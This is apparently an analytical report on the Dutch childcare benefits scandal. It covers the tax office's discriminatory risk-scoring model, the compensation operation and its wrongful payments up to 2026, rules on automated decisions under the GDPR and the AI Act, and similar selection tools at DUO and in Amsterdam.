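| Childcare benefit | 20,022 | 4,451 | 22% | 10% |
| Rent benefit | 59,987 | 988 | 1.6% | 2% |
| Both | 80,009 | 5,439 | 7% | 12% |

The government rounds the total to about 5,500 victims among more than 80,000 people. Anyone the model selected for both benefits is counted twice, so the number of individual victims is between 4,451 and 5,439, or 10% to 12% of all recognised victims.

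The true share is probably higher. The figures leave out 2013, when the model ran its first nine monthly rounds. If it selected claims in those rounds at the later average rate, and the same proportion came from future victims, the number of selected victims rises to about 6,130, or 14%. The count of selected victims also covers only parents recognised by January 2024, while the total includes parents recognised later, some of whom the model had selected. If 35,000 parents had been recognised when the analysts counted, for example, the share then would have been 16%.

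If NRC is right that 20,000 parents were wrongly compensated, and the model selected none of them, it would have selected 23% of the real victims.

None of these adjustments makes the model the main way victims came under suspicion. Even if it had selected twice as many of them as the analysts counted, three-quarters would have come under suspicion in other ways.

The share also does not measure what the model caused. The 5,439 would include a mother whose claim was selected in 2015 and approved by a caseworker, but who later lost her benefit in a CAF investigation.

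The 22% in the childcare row looks more incriminating, because it means selected parents were at least two and a half times as likely as recipients in general to become recognised victims. About 520,000 people received childcare benefit in an average year, and many more over the whole period, so recognised victims make up less than 8.4% of all recipients. But the model picked out parents with low incomes and high benefits, who had the most to lose from any check. In the file study, the share of victims was almost the same among parents selected by the high-benefit checks, which did not use the model's scores.

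The figures may understate the model's role in two ways. They leave out people whom investigators examined because a colleague had passed on a risk score, which PwC found had happened in a few CAF cases. The 1.6% is also not evidence that reviews of rent benefit, which accounted for three-quarters of the people selected, did little harm. The compensation operation was built around childcare benefit, so a tenant who wrongly lost her rent benefit after the model selected her might never be counted among the recognised victims.

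### Discrimination and ruin

The model discriminated, but the evidence suggests that it did not cause most of the ruin. The regulator established discrimination for the nationality indicator, and the government's file study acknowledges a discriminatory effect for the age of the citizen service number as well.

The model's nationality indicator is stronger evidence of unlawful discrimination than the disparities in the group it selected. Residents of the four largest cities made up 30.8% of the people with the 1,000 highest childcare scores and 12.5% of the others, although, according to the ministry, the model had no indicator for where someone lived. Other characteristics, such as income and family situation, must have produced that difference, and they could also have produced part of the difference by nationality. The case for unlawful discrimination does not depend on the size of the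 nationality gap, because the office had put nationality into the model directly.

The ministry's analysis of April 2022 gives an upper limit for the financial harm the nationality indicator could have caused. The model selected about 4,000 childcare claimants without Dutch nationality. If all of them had become recognised victims solely because of the indicator, they would make up 9% of all recognised victims. If they became victims at the same rate as other selected parents, there would be about 900 of them, or 2%. The number who lost their benefit because of the indicator must be smaller still, since most would probably have had high scores for other reasons and the office removed the indicator in 2018.

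This limit applies only to the model's nationality indicator. It does not cover the Ghanaian search, the nationality queries in CAF investigations or the attitudes of individual officials, so it cannot show how much discrimination contributed to the scandal as a whole. According to Amnesty, the cabinet admitted after *Ongekend onrecht* that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation. The model cannot explain this for parents with a second nationality, because it treated them as Dutch.

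The discrimination mattered even if the model caused only a small share of the financial ruin. A mother whose claim a caseworker approved after six weeks had still gone without money because of her nationality, and no count of victims would include her. Amnesty therefore asked the government to compensate people for the discrimination itself if the model had selected them partly because they were not Dutch. By December 2024 the government had not decided whether to offer anything for the use of the model.

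## Compensation and its errors, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the government set up an operation to compensate the parents. It initially expected several thousand victims, according to NL Times. By October 2026 the ministry had recognised some 44,000 of about 70,000 applicants as victims, and the budget was approaching €12 billion, as NPO Radio 1 reported in *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose 2017 warning memo had no effect, is now the state secretary in charge. She wants to finish the operation by the end of 2027.

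Compensation staff have to establish what the Benefits office did to a parent many years ago, largely from that office's own records.

### From registration to a settlement

A case can go through four steps:

1. **Registration.** Parents could apply until the end of 2023.
2. **First test.** An official checks quickly whether the office probably wronged the parent. If so, she gets €30,000 before anyone has worked out what she lost.
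3. **Full assessment.** A case handler goes through the benefit years using the files and the parent's own account, and pays more if the standard amounts come to over €30,000.
4. **Further damages.** A recognised victim can claim for other losses, such as medical costs, lost income or a house she had to sell.

The advantage of the fixed €30,000 payment is speed. If Anna had wrongly lost one year's benefit of €15,120, she would get about twice that amount without having to prove anything more. If she had lost three years' benefit, the payment would not cover the reclaims, and she would need the full assessment.

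The first two rounds of checking often gave different results. By 9 March 2026, 14,805 parents had failed the quick first test but gained recognition at the full assessment, according to DG Toeslagen. They make up about a third of all recognised victims. Another 92 gained recognition only after an objection. Either the first test missed many real victims or the full assessment accepted many people who were not victims, and these figures don't show which.

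The ministry had completed nearly all the full assessments by the end of 2025, according to the September 2026 progress report, published by 1848.nl as *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*. Most of the remaining work consists of objections and claims for further damages.

### The queue for further damages

By 1 June 2026 parents had filed just over 20,000 claims for further damages, and the Ministerie van Financiën expected about 26,000 in total. A committee used to assess such claims one by one, and the ministry estimated that at that pace the work would have taken at least another ten to twenty years. Parents in that queue can now choose between MijnHerstel, the ministry's online service, and the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. Both routes apply the same principles.

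| | MijnHerstel | SGH |
|---|---|---|
| How the parent claims | Lists her losses online | Tells her story, from which SGH determines an amount |
| Wait before the claim starts | None | A queue in some regions |
| Time until an offer | From about one month | About three months |
| Share of parents choosing it | One in five | Four in five |

The comparison comes from Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Trouw reported that the queue at SGH had reached 180 days, and the member of parliament Moinat put that report to the government in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Most parents still prefer SGH, probably because they want someone to listen to them and would rather not enter their losses on a website run by the ministry that wronged them.

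In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the 2027 deadline. At its current rate it would complete 4,500 claims between October 2026 and the end of 2027, instead of the more than 10,000 needed. MijnHerstel had also started slowly. By 1 March, 1,069 parents had chosen it and 130 had submitted their losses, according to a ministry letter in the government's official publications (Officiële bekendmakingen). By early July about 2,300 had signed up, but only about 75 had signed a settlement.

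The objections are also taking longer than planned. In an October letter to parliament, published by 1848.nl as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), Palmen named them as one of two reasons the deadline was under pressure. She said a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Members of parliament suggested taking the simple cases first. She replied that this was already happening, but they were not satisfied.

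Parents can ask a court to impose a penalty on the state for each day a decision is late. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer gave the state an effective incentive to decide on time. The Ministry of Finance conceded that the damages system could not handle the number of parents and had therefore not complied with the law.

A parent whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, an option the ministry opened in the summer of 2026. She has to show both the amount of her loss and that the problems with her childcare benefit caused it. This is reasonable for large claims, but a mother who was missing papers in 2014 and lost her house in 2015 may have to search for old papers again to prove what she lost as a result.

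Municipalities also help victims with matters such as housing, work and health. In October 2026 the government sent parliament a bill that would set the steps and time limits for this help and keep it available until at least 2030 (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). Victims would have to request this help by 31 August 2027, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

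The bill would also give parents abroad the same conditions and time limits. About 1,700 parents in 45 countries receive such support, half of them in Belgium. The Dutch parliament cannot solve some of their problems. The one-year pause on debt collection does not bind foreign creditors, and another country may count the compensation as wealth and stop a parent's social benefits.

### Letters that the ministry thought it did not have

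In June 2026, NRC reported that 20,000 parents had been wrongly compensated. The ministry had recognised them as victims because the tax authority appeared to have stopped their benefit without first writing to them. According to NRC's sources, many of these parents had received letters and had a chance to respond.

The mistake, if it was one, started with an assumption that Eerenberg (2026), a state secretary at the finance ministry, explained in answers to parliament. The Benefits office had no central record of the letters that caseworkers sent during manual reviews, whereas in its mass process computers produced and sent many of the letters. When the government designed the compensation policy in 2020, it started from the CAF cases, in which correspondence had been hard to trace, and officials assumed that the records of the mass process were incomplete too.

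The ministry therefore decided to believe parents who said they had not received a letter and to treat a missing letter as a ground for compensation. Eerenberg called this a political choice and noted that the lower house had broadly supported it.

Staff of the compensation operation questioned the policy before 2024. They warned that it was very generous and that the office could hardly have failed to send so many letters. In one warning, they mentioned that information about letters from a certain period still existed. According to Eerenberg, the operation assessed these warnings under the existing policy, which treated a parent as a victim if a letter was missing. This reasoning was circular, because the staff were questioning whether the letters were missing. Each time, the ministry confirmed the policy or adjusted it slightly.

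In the summer of 2024 the operation received more specific information about a register of letters sent and replies received. The ministry asked the central government's auditors to examine it and sent parliament their findings on 6 February 2026. The auditors had no doubt the records were accurate, according to NL Times.

On 7 March 2025 the operation agreed to pay one mother €430,250. Including payments to the father and three children, the family received €718,250. The operation had recognised the mother partly because it believed that the office had acted with bias when she did not respond, but the register showed that the office had sent her several requests and reminders.

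The ministry and NRC's sources disagree about why this took so long. The ministry says it acted carefully because the information was sensitive and could affect parents. The sources told NRC that state secretaries had known about the register and blocked its use, because they and senior officials feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

### Is the figure of 20,000 right?

The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure when NRC first asked, but on 3 July Palmen told parliament that the article was incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the register showed only that the office had sent a standard letter, not whether a parent was a victim.

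She has a point. The operation looks for five signs of bias:

- the office stopped the benefit without an individual assessment;
- it asked for too many documents;
- it examined the parent with zero tolerance;
- it did not ask for more information when something was missing;
- it refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A mother who received two letters, submitted eleven of her twelve bank statements and lost the whole year's benefit would still be a victim. Proof that the office sent the letters removes only one of the reasons for recognising her as one.

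The register may also be less complete for replies than for outgoing letters. Palmen wrote that it did not show whether or how people had responded, but a week later Eerenberg said it recorded the replies the office had received. Both may be right, because the office did not always register documents parents had sent. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a parent did not reply, though a recorded reply is good evidence that she did.

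The ministry recognised about 34,000 parents for at least one year because of institutional bias, according to Eerenberg. NRC's figure would amount to nearly six in ten of these parents. That is possible, but the ministry does not record how many it recognised because of a supposedly missing letter.

From February to June 2026, the state used the register in eight civil cases and each time found letters requesting information from a parent whom it had compensated for non-response. This result carries limited weight because the state had a strong incentive to use the register where it helped its defence.

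Palmen refuses to reassess everyone, because doing so would take too much work and cause great unrest among parents. But the ministry could estimate the scale of the problem without reopening anyone's case. If experienced staff compared a random sample of 400 files with the register, they could estimate the share of doubtful recognitions to within about five percentage points. Some files would remain unclear, and the ministry could report those separately. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the government had no plan to find out how much it had wrongly paid.

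### A second failure of review

If NRC is broadly right, human review failed again, this time in the parents' favour. Caseworkers in 2014 were under pressure to find money to reclaim, but after 2020 it was much safer for an official to approve a doubtful claim than to reject one from a mother whom the state might already have ruined.

In both periods, officials drew firm conclusions from gaps in a file. Caseworkers in the CAF 11 investigation took a missing invoice as a sign that the parent had committed fraud, and staff in the compensation operation took a missing letter as a sign that the office had been biased. Both relied partly on an assumption about a whole group instead of finding out what had happened to each person.

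Parents also struggled to get their own files. They asked the tax authority for them on 11 November 2019, and Menno Snel, then state secretary, promised that they would have them within a month. Jimmy Dijk, a Socialist member of parliament, recalled this promise more than six years later, in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026), because parents were still waiting. It also emerged in 2026 that the ministry had a data vault with sensitive documents and personal data that it had not shared with the parliamentary inquiry. Palmen has said that the assessments rely on the official systems, and that she wants to inform parents if anything in the vault proves relevant to them.

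The compensation errors differ from the earlier ones in who paid for them. Before 2019 a wrong decision could cost Anna nine months' income. If the state has paid 20,000 people the minimum of €30,000 by mistake, it has lost €600 million, or roughly €33 for each inhabitant of the Netherlands. The ministry has promised never to reclaim the money, so nobody has to sell a car to repay it.

This difference also makes the choice of 2020 easier to defend. Suppose NRC's figure is exactly right and officials could not tell the 20,000 from the roughly 24,000 real victims. Paying everyone the minimum would waste €600 million, and paying no one would leave 24,000 victims without help. Paying everyone is then better if going without compensation would harm the average victim by more than €25,000, which seems likely for families who had lost several years' benefit. The argument became much weaker once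 officials could consult the register, because they could then have told at least some of the two groups apart.

NRC found that the ministry had delayed help for real victims by wrongly recognising other parents as victims. Those parents can also claim further damages, so they may be ahead of real victims in the same queues.

Mistakes in a parent's favour are also harder to discover, because a parent who wrongly receives €30,000 has no reason to object, and no objection officer or judge will normally see the case. Parents who wrongly lost their benefit did have a reason to object, though few did. The payments to the family that received €718,250 came under scrutiny because the children went to court for more.

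### Children placed in care

Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of recognised victims who had been placed outside their homes between 2015 and 2020. It later raised the count to 1,675 by adding 2021 and parents the ministry had since recognised. These figures do not measure how many placements happened because of a reclaim. Families with low incomes or a single parent have more contact with child protection anyway, and the tax office's checks often affected the same families.

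In November 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared victims' families with similar families who were not victims, and did not find that being a victim had made child protection measures more likely. This is better evidence on causation than the counts, but it concerns averages, so debt, eviction or a parent's breakdown may still have been the deciding factor in individual cases.

NRC's finding is another reason for caution, because if nearly half of the recognised victims had not been wronged, any effect on the real victims would look smaller than it was. If wrongful reclaims made a placement 20% more likely, for example, the measured increase in a group where only 54% of families had been wronged would be about 11%, which is harder to distinguish from chance.

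A committee chaired by Mariëtte Hamer examined these families in *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice"). In June 2025, the cabinet announced measures for young people who were placed in care and whose parents are recognised victims. The government bases these measures on the build-up of state interventions, according to its letter of September 2026, published by 1848.nl. The state can therefore owe these young people help even if it would have placed them in care without the reclaims.

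### The children in court

On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one recognised victim, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The court found that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children themselves. The state could have foreseen that years of reclaiming childcare benefit from their mother would harm them, van Arendonk (2026) reported in *Rechter oordeelt*. The judgment was interim, so the case continues.

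The Council of State also ruled on the compensation operation that day. On 3 December, lower house members van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the state secretary about both rulings (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

Five months earlier, on 24 June, the children of the family that had received €718,250 had lost a similar case. The district court of Midden-Nederland accepted the letter register as evidence. According to Eerenberg, it found that the children had not sufficiently shown which decisions were unlawful and why. He stressed that the court had not ruled on whether their mother was a victim, which is a matter for the administrative courts. The children could still appeal.

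The state therefore uses the register to defend itself against the children of a recognised victim, while telling parliament that the register cannot show whether their mother was rightly recognised. This is legally defensible, because the compensation operation accepts a parent's account, whereas a civil court requires proof of an unlawful act. But a child cannot win damages on her mother's recognition alone, and may have to prove what was wrong with decisions that the Benefits office took when the child was in nursery.

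## Rules on risk scoring and human review since 2020

The finance ministry argued that European limits on automated decisions did not apply to the old risk model, because a caseworker examined every claim it selected. Judges, regulators and lawmakers have since tested that argument and written new rules that address it. Whether those rules would have helped a parent like Anna between 2013 and 2019 depends on which part of her treatment they cover.

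### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal consequences for a person or affect that person to a similar extent. A 1995 EU directive already contained a version of this rule. The GDPR allows three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and a law with suitable safeguards. Dutch law uses the third exception only for automated decisions that do not involve profiling.

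In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the only company able to explain the score would have had no duty to do so.

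Childcare benefit caseworkers can hardly have drawn strongly on the risk scores, because they did not know them and they left unchanged or raised 37% of the selected claims. Not knowing the scores kept caseworkers from noticing bad selections, but under the ruling it would have helped the Benefits office in court.

The office delayed a new claimant's first payment because of her place in the ranking, before anyone had opened her file. A court could well have called that an automated decision with serious consequences, and the office might then have had to pay claimants while it checked them. Many parents would have avoided a month or more without money. But the office would have reclaimed no less from them, and more from some, because a parent who receives benefit during a check has more to repay if she fails it.

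### Does risk selection need its own law?

In 2024 the finance ministry asked the state lawyer, the law firm that represents the government, whether the tax authority's selection tools fell under Article 22. The firm thought they probably could, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025). Dutch law has no exception for decisions based on profiling, so agencies would then have needed new legislation to keep using such tools.

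The data protection authority took a milder view in October 2024. If a tool only determines which files an employee handles, it does not make fully automated decisions and needs no law of its own, provided that the agency meets five conditions. The interior ministry lists them in the Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The old risk model would have done badly:

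| The regulator's condition | The Benefits office, 2013–2019 |
|---|---|
| Investigate and counter discrimination beforehand | Launched the model after one weekend, without a legal opinion on the indicators |
| Test for discrimination periodically | Looked seriously at who the model selected only at the end of 2019 |
| Allow legal consequences only after meaningful human intervention | Had a caseworker decide every claim, but often without evidence or a reminder |
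| Cause no other significant effects | Held back first payments and passed some scores to investigators |
| Let people know about the selection if a decision follows | Told neither the parent nor the caseworker why the model had selected her |

If anyone had enforced these conditions in 2013, the office could not have started using the model straight after the launch weekend, and it would probably have had to drop the nationality indicator. But the conditions mainly concern how an agency selects files, so the office could have met all five and still reclaimed €15,120 from Anna because she was €420 short.

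A separate law would have forced ministers to defend the model in public before using it, which in April 2013 would have delayed it by months at least. Parliament might still have approved it, since most members wanted tougher checks. A law that permitted risk selection in general terms could also have given the model a legal basis without any discussion of the model's indicators. In June 2026 the interior ministry announced research into when a legal basis would add protection.

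The government has little evidence on current practice. Drouen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 86 public service organisations, received 36 complete responses, and held group interviews with eleven organisations. Agencies had generally not considered the risk of discrimination explicitly when developing and managing their tools. All those interviewed checked their tools periodically, but for some this meant checking that the tool worked technically. Some were still finding out which tools they had.

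A large share of the organisations saw no connection between a person's selection and how an employee then treated their file. Drouen and colleagues did not examine the tools in use, so they could not test this. The Ministerie van BZK still concluded that, in the practices studied, meaningful human intervention always took place between selection and decision. The interviews support only the weaker conclusion that an employee always handles the file, which was also true at the Benefits office in 2014.

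The agencies also acknowledged that they do not mention prior risk selection in their decisions, although some are working on changing this. A parent who receives such a decision today may therefore be no better able to challenge her selection than Maria was. The ministry was considering whether to change the General Administrative Law Act, and promised to report to parliament in October 2026.

### What makes a review meaningful

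European data protection authorities set the basic test for human review in their 2018 guidelines. The review cannot be a token gesture, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch regulator consulted on more detailed guidance in 2025. It covers the reviewer, the design of the technology, the working process and how the organisation supervises all three. Time pressure, lack of knowledge or an unclear screen can turn a review into a formality.

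Some practices at the Benefits office would clearly fail this test. Team leaders told staff to look only at the flagged benefit because production was behind, and caseworkers stopped payments after a single unanswered letter. A regulator inspecting the teams in 2015 with this guidance could have objected to both. If caseworkers had sent reminders to everyone who failed to reply, some parents who lost their benefit would presumably have found their documents in time.

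The guidance would have helped Anna less, because her documents were complete and showed a real shortfall. A caseworker with plenty of time, full information and the freedom to disagree with the model would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule, because the office and the highest court believed the law required it.

Dutch policy remains unsettled on whether the reviewer should know about the selection. Parliament passed a motion favouring "blind" assessment where possible, and the Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* supports more research on how selection affects employees. But the Benefits office designed the successor to its risk model so that the caseworker knows the reason for the selection.

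### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

A system on the list can be exempt from these duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. The Benefits office always maintained that its model only selected claims for a caseworker, but the finance ministry classified the model as profiling, so it would not have qualified for the exemption.

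The office could also have argued that choosing a claim for a check is not the same as evaluating eligibility, and that the model was not AI. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place some uses of logistic regression outside the Act's definition, and Koemans, the Deloitte manager, did not consider the model AI either. But the model derived its weights from thousands of examples, which is close to what the definition describes. It would be odd for a model to lose its high-risk status because its builders chose an older statistical method, but the point is open to dispute.

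If the Act had applied, three of its articles would have mattered most:

- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, and override it or stop it.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.
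- Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They have to describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong.

Article 27 would probably have made the biggest difference. Anyone completing the assessment in April 2013 would have had to write down that the model was likely to select poor single mothers and people without Dutch nationality, and that a small error could cost them a year's benefit. The all-or-nothing rule and the model would then at least have been described in the same document. But the article does not require anyone to change the rule, and an organisation that believes the law was meant to produce harsh reclaims can describe them accurately and keep making them.

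Article 14 would have been hard to apply to the caseworkers, because they never saw the risk score and so could not override it. The office could have given that task to others, such as the staff who checked samples before each monthly run, but those staff confirmed nearly everything the model selected.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems they were already using before the duties start. A Dutch agency with an old risk model therefore has several years to comply, although the GDPR and the ban on discrimination already apply to it.

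### Registers and impact assessments

Without waiting for the AI Act, Dutch agencies have described the systems they use in a public algorithm register, and parliament has specifically asked for risk selection tools to be included. The register's entry *Calculate rent allowance*, for example, describes software that the Benefits office has used since 2011 to work out who is entitled to rent benefit and how much they receive.

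With a register, journalists and lawyers could have learned in 2013 that the risk model existed and, if the entry was detailed enough, that it used nationality. The regulator might then have intervened sooner. But the deputy ombudsman knew about the nationality indicator that year, and the office still kept it in the childcare model until 2018 and in the rent model until 2019. He did not have a count of whom the model selected, and a description of the indicators would not have given him one.

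The Dutch interior ministry developed the human rights impact assessment for algorithms, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, to help public bodies decide whether to use an algorithm. It updated the IAMA in February 2026 to cover the requirements of Article 27 of the EU AI Act. In June 2026 the ministry was still waiting for the EU's own template for the assessment that Article 27 requires.

Agencies also need data on sensitive characteristics to test for discrimination, but they are often not allowed to hold such data. In 2025 the CPB, the government's economic research bureau, developed a way around this with Statistics Netherlands and the unemployment agency UWV. They linked the UWV's selections to the statistics office's data on characteristics such as sex and migration background, without letting the UWV see those data. According to the Ministerie van BZK, this "selectivity scan" can also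 reveal inequalities that arise when people make the selection. Such a scan in 2013 could have given the deputy ombudsman the missing count.

### The office's own safeguards

The Benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, set out its internal rules for selection tools in *Kader met waarborgen voor selectie-instrumenten* (2023). Some of these rules correspond to what went wrong in April 2013. A developer, a lawyer and someone who knows the work must agree on the purpose, data and indicators and record their reasons. A colleague with relevant expertise then gives an independent opinion. The team must also look for proxies, such as a data item that indirectly reveals origin, and one director is responsible for the tool.

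A tool meant for repeated use must start with a pilot, and the office must evaluate the tool every year if it could have a high impact. The office must also be able to undo a delay that is plainly unjust in an individual case, which could have helped Maria. These rules would have prevented much of the haste, but not necessarily the use of an untested model on real families. A pilot counts as use under the framework, and the office has up to a year to evaluate the pilot. Had these rules applied in 2013, the office could have called the first year of the risk model a pilot.

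The framework explicitly leaves out the caseworker's own assessment, so it does not cover a caseworker's failure to send a reminder or the penalty for a missing bank statement. Dienst Toeslagen also chose to aim for lawful rather than fair selection, because it considered fairness too dependent on the circumstances. That is understandable in a technical document, but the office considered the all-or-nothing rule lawful for years, so a framework limited to lawfulness would have given its staff no reason to question the rule.

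In a later policy document, Dienst Toeslagen requires a human rights assessment for high-impact systems and bans complex self-learning systems as the basis for decisions with legal consequences. The ban might not have covered the old model, because it used a simple statistical method and caseworkers made the decisions. Under its information plan for 2026 to 2028, Dienst Toeslagen is developing its own framework for algorithms more generally.

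### The rent benefit model

The office's new approach to selection began with a small trial for rent benefit. The finance ministry told parliament in 2021 that this trial covered 500 claims, but caseworkers handled only 150, according to internal notes in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025). Caseworkers and claimants liked knowing why the office had selected a claim, and claimants appreciated the phone calls. But the calls took time, and because the office kept paying during the check, a longer conversation could mean a claimant having to repay more.

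For the second trial, in 2024, officials gave the state secretary three options. The office could select claims, check them and correct the benefits, check the selected claims without correcting anything, or only draw up the list. The first option was the most realistic test, but officials warned that people might have to repay money because of a selection that later turned out to be discriminatory. The state secretary chose it anyway, on condition that the office evaluated the results halfway through the trial.

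The trial covered 2,400 claims over seven months. The model, now called IGB-huur, selected two-thirds of them using nine criteria, such as a rent just below the legal maximum or a large difference between the rents that tenant and landlord had reported. The office drew the remaining third at random. None of the criteria was a personal characteristic like age or nationality, and the model did not learn from past decisions. The first three monthly selections still contained relatively many young people, single people without children, people with high rents for their income, and people without Dutch nationality:

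| Nationality | All rent benefit claimants | Selected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 86% | 76% |
| Other EU | 5% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 14% |

Claimants without Dutch nationality were therefore about twice as likely to be selected, down from six times under the old model. Officials could think of innocent explanations but could not yet confirm them. They continued the trial but postponed the final awards of all 2,400 people so that the office could still reverse corrections if the selection proved unlawful, a precaution it had not taken in 2013.

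In May 2025 the office reduced the nine criteria to two. One flags people who appear to own the home they claim to rent. The other flags people who have a relationship with someone at the same address who is missing from the claim. Claims flagged by either criterion were corrected more often than claims picked at random. The office was still analysing two other criteria. It dropped the rest because it could not show that they worked or because the rent benefit rules were about to change. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the remaining model would not select any group more often unfairly or without an objective explanation. The office began using the model on 1 June 2025 and continues to check random claims as well.

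This is a much better process than the one in 2013. Before the model became routine, a random comparison group showed that most of the plausible ideas of experienced staff had not been shown to work. The notes leave some doubts, however. The Ministerie van Financiën reported no "unexpected" bias in the two criteria but gave no figures by nationality. The office also counted a criterion as effective if it led to more corrections, but a correction after an unanswered letter does not prove an error. The old model's training examples had the same weakness.

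The notes also state that the criteria involve no personal data, although who owns a home and who lives with whom are clearly personal. The office analysed the model's privacy risks while work continued on broader data protection impact assessments for the whole service. According to the interior ministry's June 2026 annex, such an assessment is mandatory when an agency uses personal data for automated risk selection.

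### Childcare claims in 2026

IGB-huur does not cover childcare benefit. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën explained that the office checks whether childcare claimants meet the work requirement by comparing their claims with data from other agencies, mostly after the year ends. Caseworkers then examine a selection of the claims that the office cannot confirm this way. A link with another country plays no part in itself, but the ministry acknowledged that the office can automatically confirm claims with such a link less often. Parents with a foreign employer or a partner abroad may therefore still face more manual checks, even if nobody has made nationality a criterion.

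A more promising change does not depend on suspecting the parent. If reliable data from a nursery show that a child attends for fewer hours than the parent reported, the office writes to the parent and proposes to lower the benefit. The parent has three weeks to stop the change. In 2024 the new amounts matched the final data for a small group of just over 100 people whose results the office could isolate. The office expected to send between 5,500 and 9,000 letters in 2026. If Anna forgot to report a 10% drop in hours, a letter after two months would prevent most of the €1,512 debt, and she would not have to prove anything.

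### The student finance agency's home visits

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a discriminatory risk profile to find students who claimed the higher grant while still living at home. It stopped using the profile five years after the GDPR began to apply and more than two years after Rutte's cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal.

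The profile used three factors. It gave higher risk scores to vocational students than to university students, to younger students than to older ones, and to students registered close to their parents' home than to those registered far away. Staff then chose students from the high-risk group, and inspectors visited their registered addresses. If they concluded that a student did not live there, DUO reclaimed the extra grant and could add a fine. According to the data protection authority, DUO selected about 21,500 students for checks between 2013 and 2022, partly on the basis of these scores.

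In June 2023 journalists asked lawyers about 376 students whom DUO had accused, and found that nearly all had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample, so the finding could not show how biased DUO's selection was. DUO had no data on migration background with which to answer. The non-profit Algorithm Audit later analysed the selections using data from Statistics Netherlands and found that students with a non-European migration background were over-represented. The education minister apologised in March 2024, and in November the regulator concluded that DUO had discriminated.

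The three criteria did not include origin, but students with a migration background more often attend vocational education and more often live near their parents. DUO had never properly shown that its criteria justified the difference in treatment, though a short distance from the parents' home seems a sensible reason to suspect that a student still lives there. A rule that only banned nationality from risk models would not have changed this profile.

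DUO's human check was also more thorough than a desk review, because inspectors visited students' homes. A visit could clear a student who lived where she said she did, but it could not correct the choice of which students to visit. If two groups cheat equally often but inspectors visit one three times as often, they will catch three times as many people in that group, even if every finding is correct.

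The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, or at most about €6,100 each on average. It cancelled the reclaims and fines whether or not a student had lived at home, because DUO had obtained the evidence through an unlawful selection. Parents selected by the Benefits office's model have no comparable remedy for the selection itself, but they receive compensation if the office wronged them in other ways.

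### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do everything right in developing a model to identify welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people without missing more errors. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, who gained access to the model and its test results, reported on the project in MIT Technology Review in June 2025.

The model, called Smart Check, used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out nationality, age and gender, as well as postcodes, which could reveal origin indirectly. It chose a method whose calculations people could follow, and it consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project. The city spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte.

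Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Their first tests showed that it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western migration background more often than others, even though it had no information on their origin. To correct this, they changed how much each group's examples counted in training, and most of the difference disappeared in the next test.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model, Smart Check, for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. With so few applications, chance may have contributed to the reversal. But the model also failed at its main task, because it did not reduce the number of people under investigation and was no better than caseworkers at finding problems. The city abandoned Smart Check that November.

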